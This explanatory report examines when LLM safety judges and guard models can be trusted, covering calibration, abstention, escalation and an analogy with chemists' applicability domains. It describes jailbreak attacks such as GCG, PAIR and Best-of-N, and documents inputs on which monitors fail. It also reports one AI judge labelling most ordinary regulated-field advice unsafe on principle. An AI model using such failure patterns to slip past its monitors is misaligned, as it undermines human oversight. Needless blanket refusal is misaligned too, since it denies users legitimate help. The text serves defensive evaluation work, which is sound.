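# Where an LLM safety judge can be trusted, and how to check before relying on its verdict

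## What does it mean to trust a safety judge on a single input?

A safety judge is a language model that labels a prompt, a response or both as harmful or harmless. Developers use them to score safety tests, which can produce more answers than people have time to read, and to filter live traffic, where the verdict often has to arrive before the user sees the answer. Some judges are guard models, which developers fine-tune for this task and usually run on live traffic. Others are general-purpose models that follow a written instruction.

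A judge's published accuracy is an average over a test set. But someone deciding whether to trust a single verdict needs to know how often the judge is right on that kind of input.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes an early guard model whose input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with notes on what each one allows, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it also lists the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is classed as safe, but the reply is classed as unsafe under criminal planning.

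Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges the Judges?* that, conversely, a clearly harmful question can receive a safe refusal. If a judge labels the refusal harmful because of the question, it has raised a false alarm, which means it labelled a harmless input harmful. The opposite error, labelling a harmful input harmless, is a miss.

Although the judge's output is text, a probability lies behind the first word of it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the model's raw scores z for the two label words and rescale them to sum to one:

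p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

The larger of the two probabilities then serves as a confidence score, a number derived from the judge's output that indicates how certain the verdict is. Some systems instead prompt the judge to rate its confidence, for example from 1 to 10.

Fine-tuned and prompted judges differ in where they get the line between harmful and harmless. Llama Guard's came from 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house experts labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditionally trained classifier is never given the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from the examples. A prompted judge is given the rule at the time of use. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for instance, scored six safety test sets with one short instruction asking whether the response gave actionable help with the harmful request. The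 two types overlap, because Llama Guard accepts new categories in its prompt and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to reason about whatever policy a developer supplies. Prompted judges are easier to adapt, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

How to check a verdict also depends on whether the judge is a fine-tuned or a general-purpose model. The developer of a fine-tuned judge can compare a new input with the examples used in training. A general-purpose model learned from so much text that almost any input would count as similar to its training data, so its operator has to assemble a reference set of examples, preferably with known labels, and compare each new input with those.

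How much a single error matters depends on how the verdict is used. To score a safety test, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counted a response as unsafe when at least two of three guard models flagged it. One wrong label among thousands barely changes the final rate, and false alarms partly cancel misses. Errors don't average out this way in live traffic, where each verdict determines how one request is handled. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small classifiers that detect restricted biology requests and send them to a less capable model. A false alarm there gives a legitimate biologist a worse answer, and a miss may help someone dangerous.

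### Why average accuracy says little about one input

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 900 on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones. If it is right on 95% of the familiar inputs and 55% of the unfamiliar ones, it gives 855 plus 55 correct verdicts, for an overall accuracy of 91%.

The 91% figure understates the judge's accuracy on familiar inputs and greatly overstates it on unfamiliar ones, where the judge does little better than chance. Unfamiliar inputs make up a tenth of the total but account for half of the 90 errors. If they rose to half of the traffic, overall accuracy would drop to 75% without any change in the judge. The figure also doesn't show whether the errors are harmless content flagged or harmful content missed. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that this varies widely between models, with one flagging 85% of harmless content and another missing 54% of harmful content.

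Unfamiliarity is one of three reasons why a verdict can be less reliable than average. It arises easily because training sets are uneven. When Inan and colleagues collected prompts for Llama Guard, they kept only the opening message of each conversation, and 3,915 of those prompts concern criminal planning while 89 concern suicide and self-harm. Such data contain few examples like a long role-play that drifts towards self-harm. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which two later guard models never put manipulation or infidelity by an AI companion in the right category.

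A judge's verdict can also be unreliable when an input lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe, even if the judge was trained on similar inputs. The developers of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, found such inputs in their own training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how they split the data in half, trained a strict and a permissive version of the model on one half, and applied both to the other. Where the two versions disagreed, the developers replaced the label with "controversial". The versions differed in the proportion of safe to unsafe examples they were trained on, so the verdict on these inputs depended on a choice that had nothing to do with the inputs themselves.

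A judge can also correctly apply the policy it learned and still give the wrong verdict for a user whose policy differs. Llama Guard's guidelines call a reply to someone who expresses suicidal intent inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is supportive. An operator whose rules permit a supportive reply without those links will get false alarms, however well the judge has learned its task. The Qwen3Guard report shows how large the effect can be. It scores the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, counting "controversial" first as unsafe and then as safe. The model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms) fell from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis prompts but rose from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat. The scores moved in opposite directions because the two sets were labelled with different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

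Prompted judges have the same problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compares six models' assessments of advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all, and the other judges mostly disagreed. Comparing the input with past inputs would not settle which judge is right, because the dispute is about the rule for what counts as unsafe.

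### Terms for measuring reliability

A program can compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that related ones tend to be close together. For example, "how do I pick a lock" should be closer to "opening a door without the key" than to a bread recipe. An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different source or kind of data than the reference set, such as a twenty-turn role-play when the reference set contains only single questions. A novelty score measures how different an input is from the reference set, without using the judge's verdict.

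A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 90 of every 100 verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by grouping verdicts by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Liu and colleagues found an average gap of more than 10 percentage points in all nine guard models they examined, mostly because the models gave confidence above 90% too often.

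Even a well-calibrated judge may not show which of its verdicts to trust. In the example of 1,000 verdicts, a judge that gave every verdict a confidence of 91% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for telling a good verdict from a bad one. In Hu's experiments, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a suitable constant, cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed neither the verdicts nor their order of confidence, so the confidence scores were no better at separating good verdicts from bad ones.

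The operator uses that order to decide which verdicts to accept. The answer rate is the share of inputs on which the operator accepts the judge's verdict without further review, and the accepted error rate is the share of those accepted verdicts that are wrong. In the example, accepting only the 900 familiar verdicts would give an answer rate of 90% and an accepted error rate of 5%, down from 9%. Most of the literature calls these rates coverage and selective risk. (Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to predictions.) *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, one that nobody will review.

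Real trade-offs can be much steeper than the one in the example. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) includes results for JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each allowed label and no text. For one configuration, accepting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 cut the error rate among accepted verdicts from 30.5% to 15.5%, but only 48.7% of cases then got an answer.

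The last measure, AUROC, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose the positives are wrong verdicts and the score is lack of confidence. An AUROC of 0.84 then means that if we pick one wrong and one correct verdict at random, the wrong one has the lower confidence 84% of the time.

A novelty score's AUROC depends heavily on what counts as a positive. A score that perfectly separates the 100 unfamiliar inputs from the 900 familiar ones has an AUROC of 1.0 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but only 0.72 for detecting wrong verdicts, counting ties as half. The second figure is lower because half of the errors are on familiar inputs, where the score does not separate wrong verdicts from correct ones.

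### Describing the region and testing each input

Before relying on the judge, someone has to describe the region of inputs where it is reliable and state how reliable it is there, and then check whether each new input falls inside that region. Chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure call such a region an applicability domain.

A description of the inputs a judge handles well is of little use without a test of whether a new input fits it. A judge may be 95% correct on single-turn English questions about weapons or drugs, but if a long conversation in Telugu goes through the same filter, the verdict will look like any other. A novelty score is also of little use without a description, because operators can't interpret a score of 0.7 until someone has measured the judge's error rate on inputs with that score. The test also has to work without the true label, since an operator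 who knew the label wouldn't need a judge.

The general form of this problem is classification with a "reject option", which *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces back to work by Chow in 1970. In the usual setup, as *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes it, a selection function accepts or withholds each of the classifier's predictions. The simplest selection function computes a score for each prediction and accepts those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the share of inputs that get an answer. It also reduces the error rate among accepted predictions if wrong predictions tend to score lower than correct ones.

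### What can follow a failed test

When an input fails the test, the operator can send it to a person, pass it to a stronger judge, or go without a verdict.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, decide when to use human review by comparing the cost of a reviewer's time with the cost of an error that gets through. Suppose an error costs ten times as much as a review, and reviewers always find the right label. Review is then worth the cost whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%. In the example, that sends the 100 unfamiliar inputs to people and leaves the 900 familiar ones to the judge. Bachar and colleagues also let the judge return a code instead of a verdict when evidence is missing or the policy has a gap. Cases with missing evidence go to senior reviewers. Policy gaps prompt a change to the guidelines or further training, which makes sense because a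 reviewer with the same incomplete guidelines would also be guessing.

Uncertain verdicts can be passed to a stronger judge, which is cheaper than a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task where the judge picks the better of two answers, accepting JEV's confident verdicts and passing the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, the combination escalated 31% of cases and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. On two new, harder sets, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of cases. Escalation only helps if the second judge is reliable where the first is not. When Li and colleagues had judges assess free prose without reference text, every language model they tried was confident but performed close to chance.

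In a safety test, the evaluator can simply set aside items without a verdict and report how many there were. The resulting rate of unsafe answers then applies only to the remaining items, which are likely to be easier. On live traffic the user is waiting, so the system needs a default for inputs without a verdict. Blocking them turns every harmless one into a false alarm, and allowing them turns every harmful one into a miss. A possible compromise is to answer with a less capable model, as Anthropic does for flagged biology requests.

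## How much does a judge's accuracy vary between kinds of input?

The judge in the example above was right on 95% of familiar inputs and 55% of unfamiliar ones. Researchers have measured differences of about that size in real judges. Accuracy depends on which model wrote the response, how an attacker obtained it, and the response's form, subject and language.

### Responses to attacks

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary model outputs, but safety researchers then use it to score jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, tested whether judges validated on ordinary outputs are still accurate on jailbreaks.

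The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and sent them to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, and a small and a large version of Google's Gemma 3. They left some requests unchanged and altered others with one of four attacks. GCG adds a string of characters, found by search, that makes the model more likely to agree to the request. GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide the search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of the request with random character changes and keeps the response that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful.

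People then rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and got the other 4,272 ratings through Labelbox, a labelling service. When they reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about what was harmful.

The main comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges were Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance, at 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the combination of model and attack. When requests were unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama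 3.1's responses and 58% of the large Gemma's. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on one model's responses as on another's.

Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1's responses, JailJudge's AUROC for telling harmful from harmless ranged from 0.48 (about chance) under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

A judge's errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. Best-of-N is prone to this kind of overestimate because it samples many responses and counts as a success if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would flag about ten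 in 10,000 harmless attempts.

The audit covered only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attacks fail and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. People found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) harmful. (The paper prints this share as 78%, but it also reports that the number of responses fell at each step from rating 1 to rating 5, so ratings 3 to 5, which count as harmful, can't make up more than 60%.) The four judges were therefore tested on hard cases, since StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set. If flagged responses made up a tenth of all traffic and the judges were right on 99% of the rest, their overall accuracy would be about 95%. The audit also can't show how often the judges miss harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

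### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A plain refusal is easy to recognise. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also examines responses that don't refuse but give the user nothing harmful. It defines a harmful response as one that is unsafe, addresses the request and provides real help with it. Telling someone that a bottle filled with water is a bomb doesn't meet this definition because it provides no real help.

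The dataset has more than 3,500 pairs of requests and answers, with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones for each harmful request. Three of the harmless answers refuse, warn the user or suggest something safer. Three others answer a different harmful request, one repeats the user's request, and one agrees to help and then stops, as in "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide.

A judge gets full marks on a request if it scores all four harmful answers above every harmless one. It gets no marks if a refusal, warning or redirection scores as high as any harmful answer, and half or three-quarters if only irrelevant or useless answers score that high. The test is strict enough that a judge can label most individual answers correctly and still do badly. The table shows five judges' overall scores and how reliably each ranked harmful answers above particular kinds of harmless ones.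 A perfect score is 1.

| Judge | Refusal | Irrelevant answer | Repeated request | Empty agreement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, StrongREJECT prompt | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o, JailbreakBench prompt | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.506 | 0.730 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.484 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.786 | 0.299 | 0.436 |
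| Llama Guard 4 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.392 |

ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, was perfect on refusals but almost always wrong on empty agreement. The JailbreakBench prompt includes an instruction to treat empty agreement as safe, yet GPT-4o still gave those answers an average harmfulness of 0.961 out of 1. The HarmBench classifier scored low on refusals because it often missed harmful content that an attacker had presented as a cautionary example, and so ranked that content no higher than a refusal.

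ROUGE-1 recall, a simple measure of the share of words in a reference answer that also occur in the response, did better than all of these judges, scoring 0.823 overall. It does well on responses that agree to a request without fulfilling it, because "Sure, here is a guide" shares few words with an actual guide. But it needs a harmful reference answer for each request, which makes it impractical for live traffic.

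Yang, Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 examples, most of them labelled using ROUGE scores. It reached 0.967 on empty agreement and 0.896 overall. Developers can apparently fix much of a weakness like this with little effort once they know about it.

The same paper reports that the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 82.5% of the time on HarmBench's own validation set. Its 45% and 58% in the audit come from a much harder selection. Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of harm. The audit's raters looked for willingness to comply and could count faulty instructions as harmful, while HarmMetric Eval treats useless instructions as harmless, so no judge can satisfy both definitions on such a response.

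### Differences between subjects and languages

Subject matter affects false alarms and misses differently. To measure both, Hu put seven existing benchmarks into one format for Safety-Flag. Each supplied 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, and every judge decided whether to flag each one. The table gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate, in per cent, for three of the six general-purpose models.

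| Benchmark and content | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails: responses covering many harms | 30 / 18 | 22 / 38 | 7 / 94 |
| XSTest: safe prompts that sound dangerous, and unsafe counterparts | 28 / 0 | 36 / 0 | 9 / 16 |
| Ethics: moral and immoral actions | 9 / 9 | 43 / 6 | 3 / 79 |
| WildGuard: prompts, including jailbreaks | 18 / 14 | 28 / 16 | 6 / 31 |
| Aegis: user prompts and interactions | 20 / 9 | 65 / 4 | 41 / 21 |
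| ToxiChat: offensive dialogue | 6 / 6 | 27 / 7 | 2 / 66 |
| ToxiGen: statements about social groups | 19 / 5 | 61 / 0 | 1 / 72 |

Qwen2.5-32B was right on 86% of all items, but on about 76% in BeaverTails and 94% in ToxiChat. OLMo missed 54% of harmful content overall, but its miss rate ranged from 16% on XSTest to 94% on BeaverTails. On Aegis it raised more false alarms than it had misses, so someone who knew only its averages would have prepared for the wrong error there. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless content overall, but every harmless item in Ethics and 66% of those in BeaverTails. Each rate rests on about 100 items, so a figure of 30% is uncertain by roughly 9 percentage points either way, which is far smaller than the largest differences.

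Even these figures hold only for one version of the prompt. The models answered A to flag an item or B to leave it alone. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, and the main type of error reversed in four of the twelve cases. On Ethics, OLMo went from 3% false alarms and 80% misses to 73% false alarms and 2% misses. The inputs were the same, so an operator who rewrites a judge's prompt needs to measure its accuracy again.

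When nobody has labelled the right answers, disagreement between judges can put a lower limit on their errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini respond to 300 requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as assessing someone's credit, and to 56 requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. Six language models then judged whether each response was safe. In English, any two judges agreed on average 74% of the time about the regulated requests and 92% of the time about the others. When two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong under any single rule for what counts as safe, so the judges' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. That puts it at 13% or more for the regulated requests and 4% or more for the others. The true rates could be much higher, since judges can also agree on a wrong verdict.

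An agreement rate of 74% can be no better than chance, since two judges who each label 90% of responses safe at random will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was −0.04 for the regulated requests and 0.60 for the violent and criminal ones. The regulated score was low partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the advice unsafe on principle.

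The researchers also translated the material into five other languages with Google Translate. They used Llama Guard 4 to check the requests, and it labelled 64% of the regulated ones safe in English but only 30% in Hindi and 32% in Telugu. At least a third of its verdicts therefore changed between English and Hindi, though translation errors may explain some of the changes. In one case, a human reviewer agreed with a judge's Hindi verdict rather than its English one. GPT-4o mini had predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence with no warning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi.

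The audit's ReliableBench is meant to be a more reliable test. It contains 41 of the 100 HarmBench requests, chosen because the judges assessed responses to them most accurately. Average accuracy rose to 70% on these requests, and the improvement held across attacks and models. But the judges were still wrong on almost a third of the responses, and selecting requests this way requires human labels.

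### Agreement and confidence as warning signs

An operator without labels might ask several judges and trust their verdict when they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this idea with a score based on p, the share of judges that call a response harmful:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for three against one, and 0 for an even split. The researchers averaged this score for each request and compared the average with the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges almost completely agreed but were consistently wrong.

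The four judges tended to get the same responses wrong. The researchers collected 971 responses on which at most one judge matched the human label and published them as JudgeStressTest. To see whether such responses are hard for judges in general, they measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three all got wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of these, compared with 54% overall. If the judges had erred independently, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. Adding judges therefore makes a wrong verdict on such responses look more certain.

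Confidence was more useful in Hu's experiments, although the models' stated probabilities were far too high. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, worked best with constants ranging from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama 3.1. If the raw scores for the two labels differ by 9, dividing them by 9 reduces the judge's confidence from 99.99% to 73%. For Llama 3.1, scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 12. Before scaling, the gap was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. A single constant lowers confidence on both, including the harmful items, where it was already about right.

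Hu also simulated sending the half of items with the lowest confidence to human reviewers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the error rate on the remaining items from 13.6% to 4.4%. Sending only the least confident fifth would have lowered it to 7.3%. OLMo benefited much less, with its error rate falling from 32.2% to 24.7% when half of the items were sent for review. Choosing items at random would not have lowered either model's error rate, so the confidence scores were useful for both.

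OLMo's error rate fell to 19.3% when Hu chose the least confident half within each benchmark and averaged the results. This suggests that the same confidence level meant different things on different benchmarks. Choosing within each benchmark made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-32B, whose error rate was 4.9%. Knowing the kind of input can therefore add information that is missing from some judges' confidence.

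### What a documented scope can tell a user

Most of these measurements come from researchers outside the companies that built the judges. A new user is more likely to start with the developer's documentation, which typically lists supported languages, types of harm and an input format.

Granite Guardian 4.1, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that IBM released in April 2026, can check prompts and responses for safety, hallucinations and faulty function calls. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026), the model's documentation, restricts its use to yes-or-no scoring with a prescribed template. Users can also write their own criteria, but Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from a service for running models on one's own computer, advises testing these before production use. It lists English as the only supported language.

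An operator can use these statements to decide what to avoid or test first. Running the model with a different template would be a mistake, given how much a small change to the prompt affected the models in Safety-Flag. The documentation also offers no support for relying on the model to judge Telugu conversations.

But a model may still work well in a language its developer doesn't support. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that earlier versions of Granite Guardian, which IBM trained only on English, led a comparison that included French, German, Italian and Spanish. Finding where accuracy drops requires testing the model, because the list of languages shows only what the developer is prepared to support.

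A judge can also be inaccurate in a language it supports. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists eight supported languages and 14 categories of harm for Meta's guard model. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items in Safety-Flag, which is entirely in English. Some of those items may fall outside the model's 14 categories, because each benchmark kept its own definition of harm.

The list of harm types in a guard model's policy is more helpful for predicting which error to expect. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed 50.2% of harmful items in Safety-Flag, including most of those in BeaverTails, but it had the lowest false-alarm rate of the four guard models, 3.8%. An operator should expect a guard model with a narrow policy to miss harms that the policy leaves out. WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items and Aegis 16.7%, but each had trained on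 data that overlapped with the benchmark of the same name. Hu left the Ethics benchmark out of this comparison because the guard models' policies don't cover everyday morality.

*GuardSet-X* (2025) compared 19 guard models and found that different models were strong in different domains, and that they were more reliable on conversations than on single requests. It also found that newer versions in the same series covered more risks but could do worse on common ones, so an operator who upgrades to a version with broader coverage should retest the harms that the old version handled.

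A documented scope is also hard to apply to each new input. Before the judge runs, a program can detect the text's language and check that it follows the template. Deciding whether the text belongs to a listed type of harm is much harder, because that is part of the judge's own task. A judge that fails to recognise a veiled threat as violence can't identify it as within scope. A list of languages and harm types also leaves out which model wrote a response and whether the response only pretends to help. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes in style could also noticeably alter judges' performance. To check for these properties, an operator needs a way to compare the text itself with examples on which the judge has already been tested.

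## How do chemists decide where a toxicity model may be used?

Chemists have long compared new molecules with tested ones. Regulators must assess tens of thousands of substances, far more than laboratories can test for every possible harm, so they sometimes accept a computer prediction instead of an experiment. The prediction usually comes from a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR), a model that predicts a molecule's properties, such as toxicity to fish, from its structure.

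To build a QSAR, a chemist collects molecules whose toxicity has already been measured in laboratories. The chemist describes each molecule with numbers called descriptors, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in oil rather than water. The chemist then fits a statistical model that relates the descriptors to toxicity, and uses the model to predict the toxicity of untested molecules. The approach assumes that molecules with similar structures behave similarly.

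The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) uses alcohols to illustrate the limits of a toxicity model. Suppose a chemist measures how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol act as narcotics, and finds a straight-line relationship with molecular weight. The chemist can use the line to predict the effect of pentanol, whose weight falls between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five alcohols and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the model's applicability domain. The relationship may or may not continue beyond the tested range. In one series of aldehydes, molecules with more than ten carbon atoms act by a different mechanism, so the relationship found in the shorter ones no longer holds.

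### From five principles to a legal condition

In November 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of industrialised countries, agreed on five principles for validating QSARs. An expert group had tried out an earlier version in eleven case studies. Under the principles, a model for regulatory use should come with:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property it predicts
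2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. measures of how well it fits its own data and predicts new data
5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

The standard definition of a model's applicability domain comes from *Current status of methods for defining the applicability domain of (quantitative) structure-activity relationships* (Netzeva, Worth and colleagues, 2005). The domain is the range of chemical structures and responses within which the model "makes predictions with a given reliability". The response is the predicted property, so a prediction of much higher toxicity than anything in the training data can also be outside the domain.

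The definition doesn't specify how reliable the predictions must be. The OECD's 2007 guidance adopts it and explains that no absolute boundary separates reliable from unreliable predictions. Widening the domain provides predictions for more molecules but includes more that the model predicts badly. Regulators therefore face the same trade-off as an operator who weighs a judge's answer rate against its accepted error rate.

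The guidance also warns that a prediction inside the domain can still be wrong, for example when the molecule acts by a mechanism the model doesn't capture. Simple esters act as narcotics in aquatic animals, and adding a halogen atom such as chlorine to a plain hydrocarbon chain doesn't change how the hydrocarbon acts. But an ester with a halogen right next to the ester group reacts with large biological molecules and is far more toxic. A check that looked for each fragment separately could recognize both and miss the danger of combining them.

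The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, made the domain a legal condition. According to REACHonline's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, a company may use a QSAR result instead of a test only if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within its domain, the result is adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the documentation is adequate. A company can reuse evidence that a model is valid, but it has to check the domain for each new substance.

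### Four tests for a single prediction

The 2004 principles are about models, and some companies took the acceptance of a model to mean that all its predictions were valid, a misunderstanding the European Chemicals Agency describes in *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation* (2024). The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four tests for each prediction. The table gives an example of a problem under each test, drawing partly on *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results* (Gissi, 2023), a presentation by one of the project's leaders.

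| Test | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Correct input | The company gives only a registry number, which could refer to more than one structure |
| Substance within the domain | The substance belongs to a class that the developer excluded |
| Reliable prediction | The model misclassifies a close relative of the substance |
| Outcome fit for purpose | The model predicts a solubility of 0.09 mg/L with high uncertainty, and the legal limit is 0.10 |

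Assessors divide each test into smaller checks and rate their uncertainty about each one as low, medium or high. The OECD suggests accepting predictions whose overall uncertainty is low or medium, although each authority can set its own requirements.

Domain and reliability are separate tests because they use different information. To test the domain, an assessor applies the criteria that the developer published with the model. To test reliability, the assessor considers any other evidence about the particular prediction, including the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy on similar substances, how much training data it had on this kind of molecule, and experiments done after its release.

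Gissi uses an amine with a straight chain of eight carbon atoms to show how an assessor might judge a model's accuracy on similar substances. If the model does well on related amines with six to ten carbons, uncertainty is low. If the only related amines with data have three to six carbons, uncertainty is medium even if the model does well on them. If the model misclassifies one of the amines with six to ten carbons, uncertainty is high. The OECD gives more weight to related substances that were not in the training set, because success on those is better evidence that the model will work on a new substance.

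A prediction can fail the domain test and still be acceptable. ECHA doesn't reject a prediction just because one descriptor is slightly out of range, provided the model does well on very similar substances and the assessor finds no other problem. Assessment normally stops if a substance is clearly outside the domain, but in borderline cases acceptance depends on the reliability test.

A prediction can also pass the domain test but still be unreliable. Suppose a model predicts that a substance will not cause skin allergies, but chemists know that the substance binds to proteins, which is one way such allergies start. The OECD then requires further explanation before an assessor relies on the prediction.

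Predictions of "no effect" need particular care when a model looks for fragments linked to toxicity, known as alerts. If it finds none, the molecule may be harmless, or the model may have no information about its fragments. ECHA does not accept the absence of alerts as evidence on its own. A safety judge's "safe" verdict can be ambiguous in the same way.

ECHA also usually rejects predictions from the Danish QSAR Database, which marks each substance as inside or outside the domain without explaining why. The agency cannot check those labels independently.

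An accurate model can still be unfit for a particular purpose. Some models predict how quickly a chemical starts to break down, but a regulator may need to know how long it takes to break down completely. Even a perfect prediction of the start wouldn't tell them that. A safety judge that correctly applies someone else's policy has the same problem.

The OECD added a standard form for reporting results that combine several predictions to the second edition of its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024). Under the framework, agreement between models can reduce uncertainty if the models are independent, for example because they use different training data or descriptors, but not if they share the same weakness. The four safety judges in the jailbreak audit would not have counted as independent, since they tended to get the same responses wrong.

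### Applicability, reliability and decidability

Chemists have not always separated these tests. The *applicability domain* entry in the glossary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines the domain as the space where predictions "are considered to be reliable", which treats being inside the domain and being reliable as the same thing. In *Applicability domain*, Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) objected that methods based on different definitions confuse users and are almost impossible to compare. They proposed separating confidence in the model, in the prediction and in the decision.

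*Applicability Domain*, a later presentation (Hanser, 2018), arranges these as three questions in a fixed order. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new molecule containing a boronic acid group causes mutations. Its model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote on the answer.

*Applicability* is whether the model can be used for this molecule. The developer sets the limits, such as the permitted types of compound and descriptor ranges. If the training set contained no boronic acids, the molecule is outside the applicability domain and the company should stop. Suppose the developer has since added some and retrained the model, so the molecule now passes.

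*Reliability* depends on the training data for similar molecules. The company checks how similar the closest training molecules are, whether their laboratory results are trustworthy, and whether the model predicted them correctly when the developer left them out of training. The company decides how much evidence it needs, and it needs more for a final safety assessment than for a first screening because a wrong answer does more harm there. For example, a prediction for a boronic acid is more reliable if the closest boronic acids in the training set have good data and the model predicted them correctly.

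*Decidability* is whether the result is clear enough to act on. If 52 of 100 trees vote that the molecule causes mutations and 48 vote that it doesn't, the company should report the result as undecided, even though the molecule passed both earlier checks. If 95 trees agree, the company can probably act on the result. The user also sets the threshold for how many trees must agree.

The check for unfamiliar fragments should come before the vote because a lopsided vote is weak evidence about a molecule if the model's training data didn't cover its fragments. All the trees might agree simply because none of them had any data on boronic acids. For a safety judge, the vote corresponds to a confidence score and the fragment check to a novelty score.

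### The VEGA domain index

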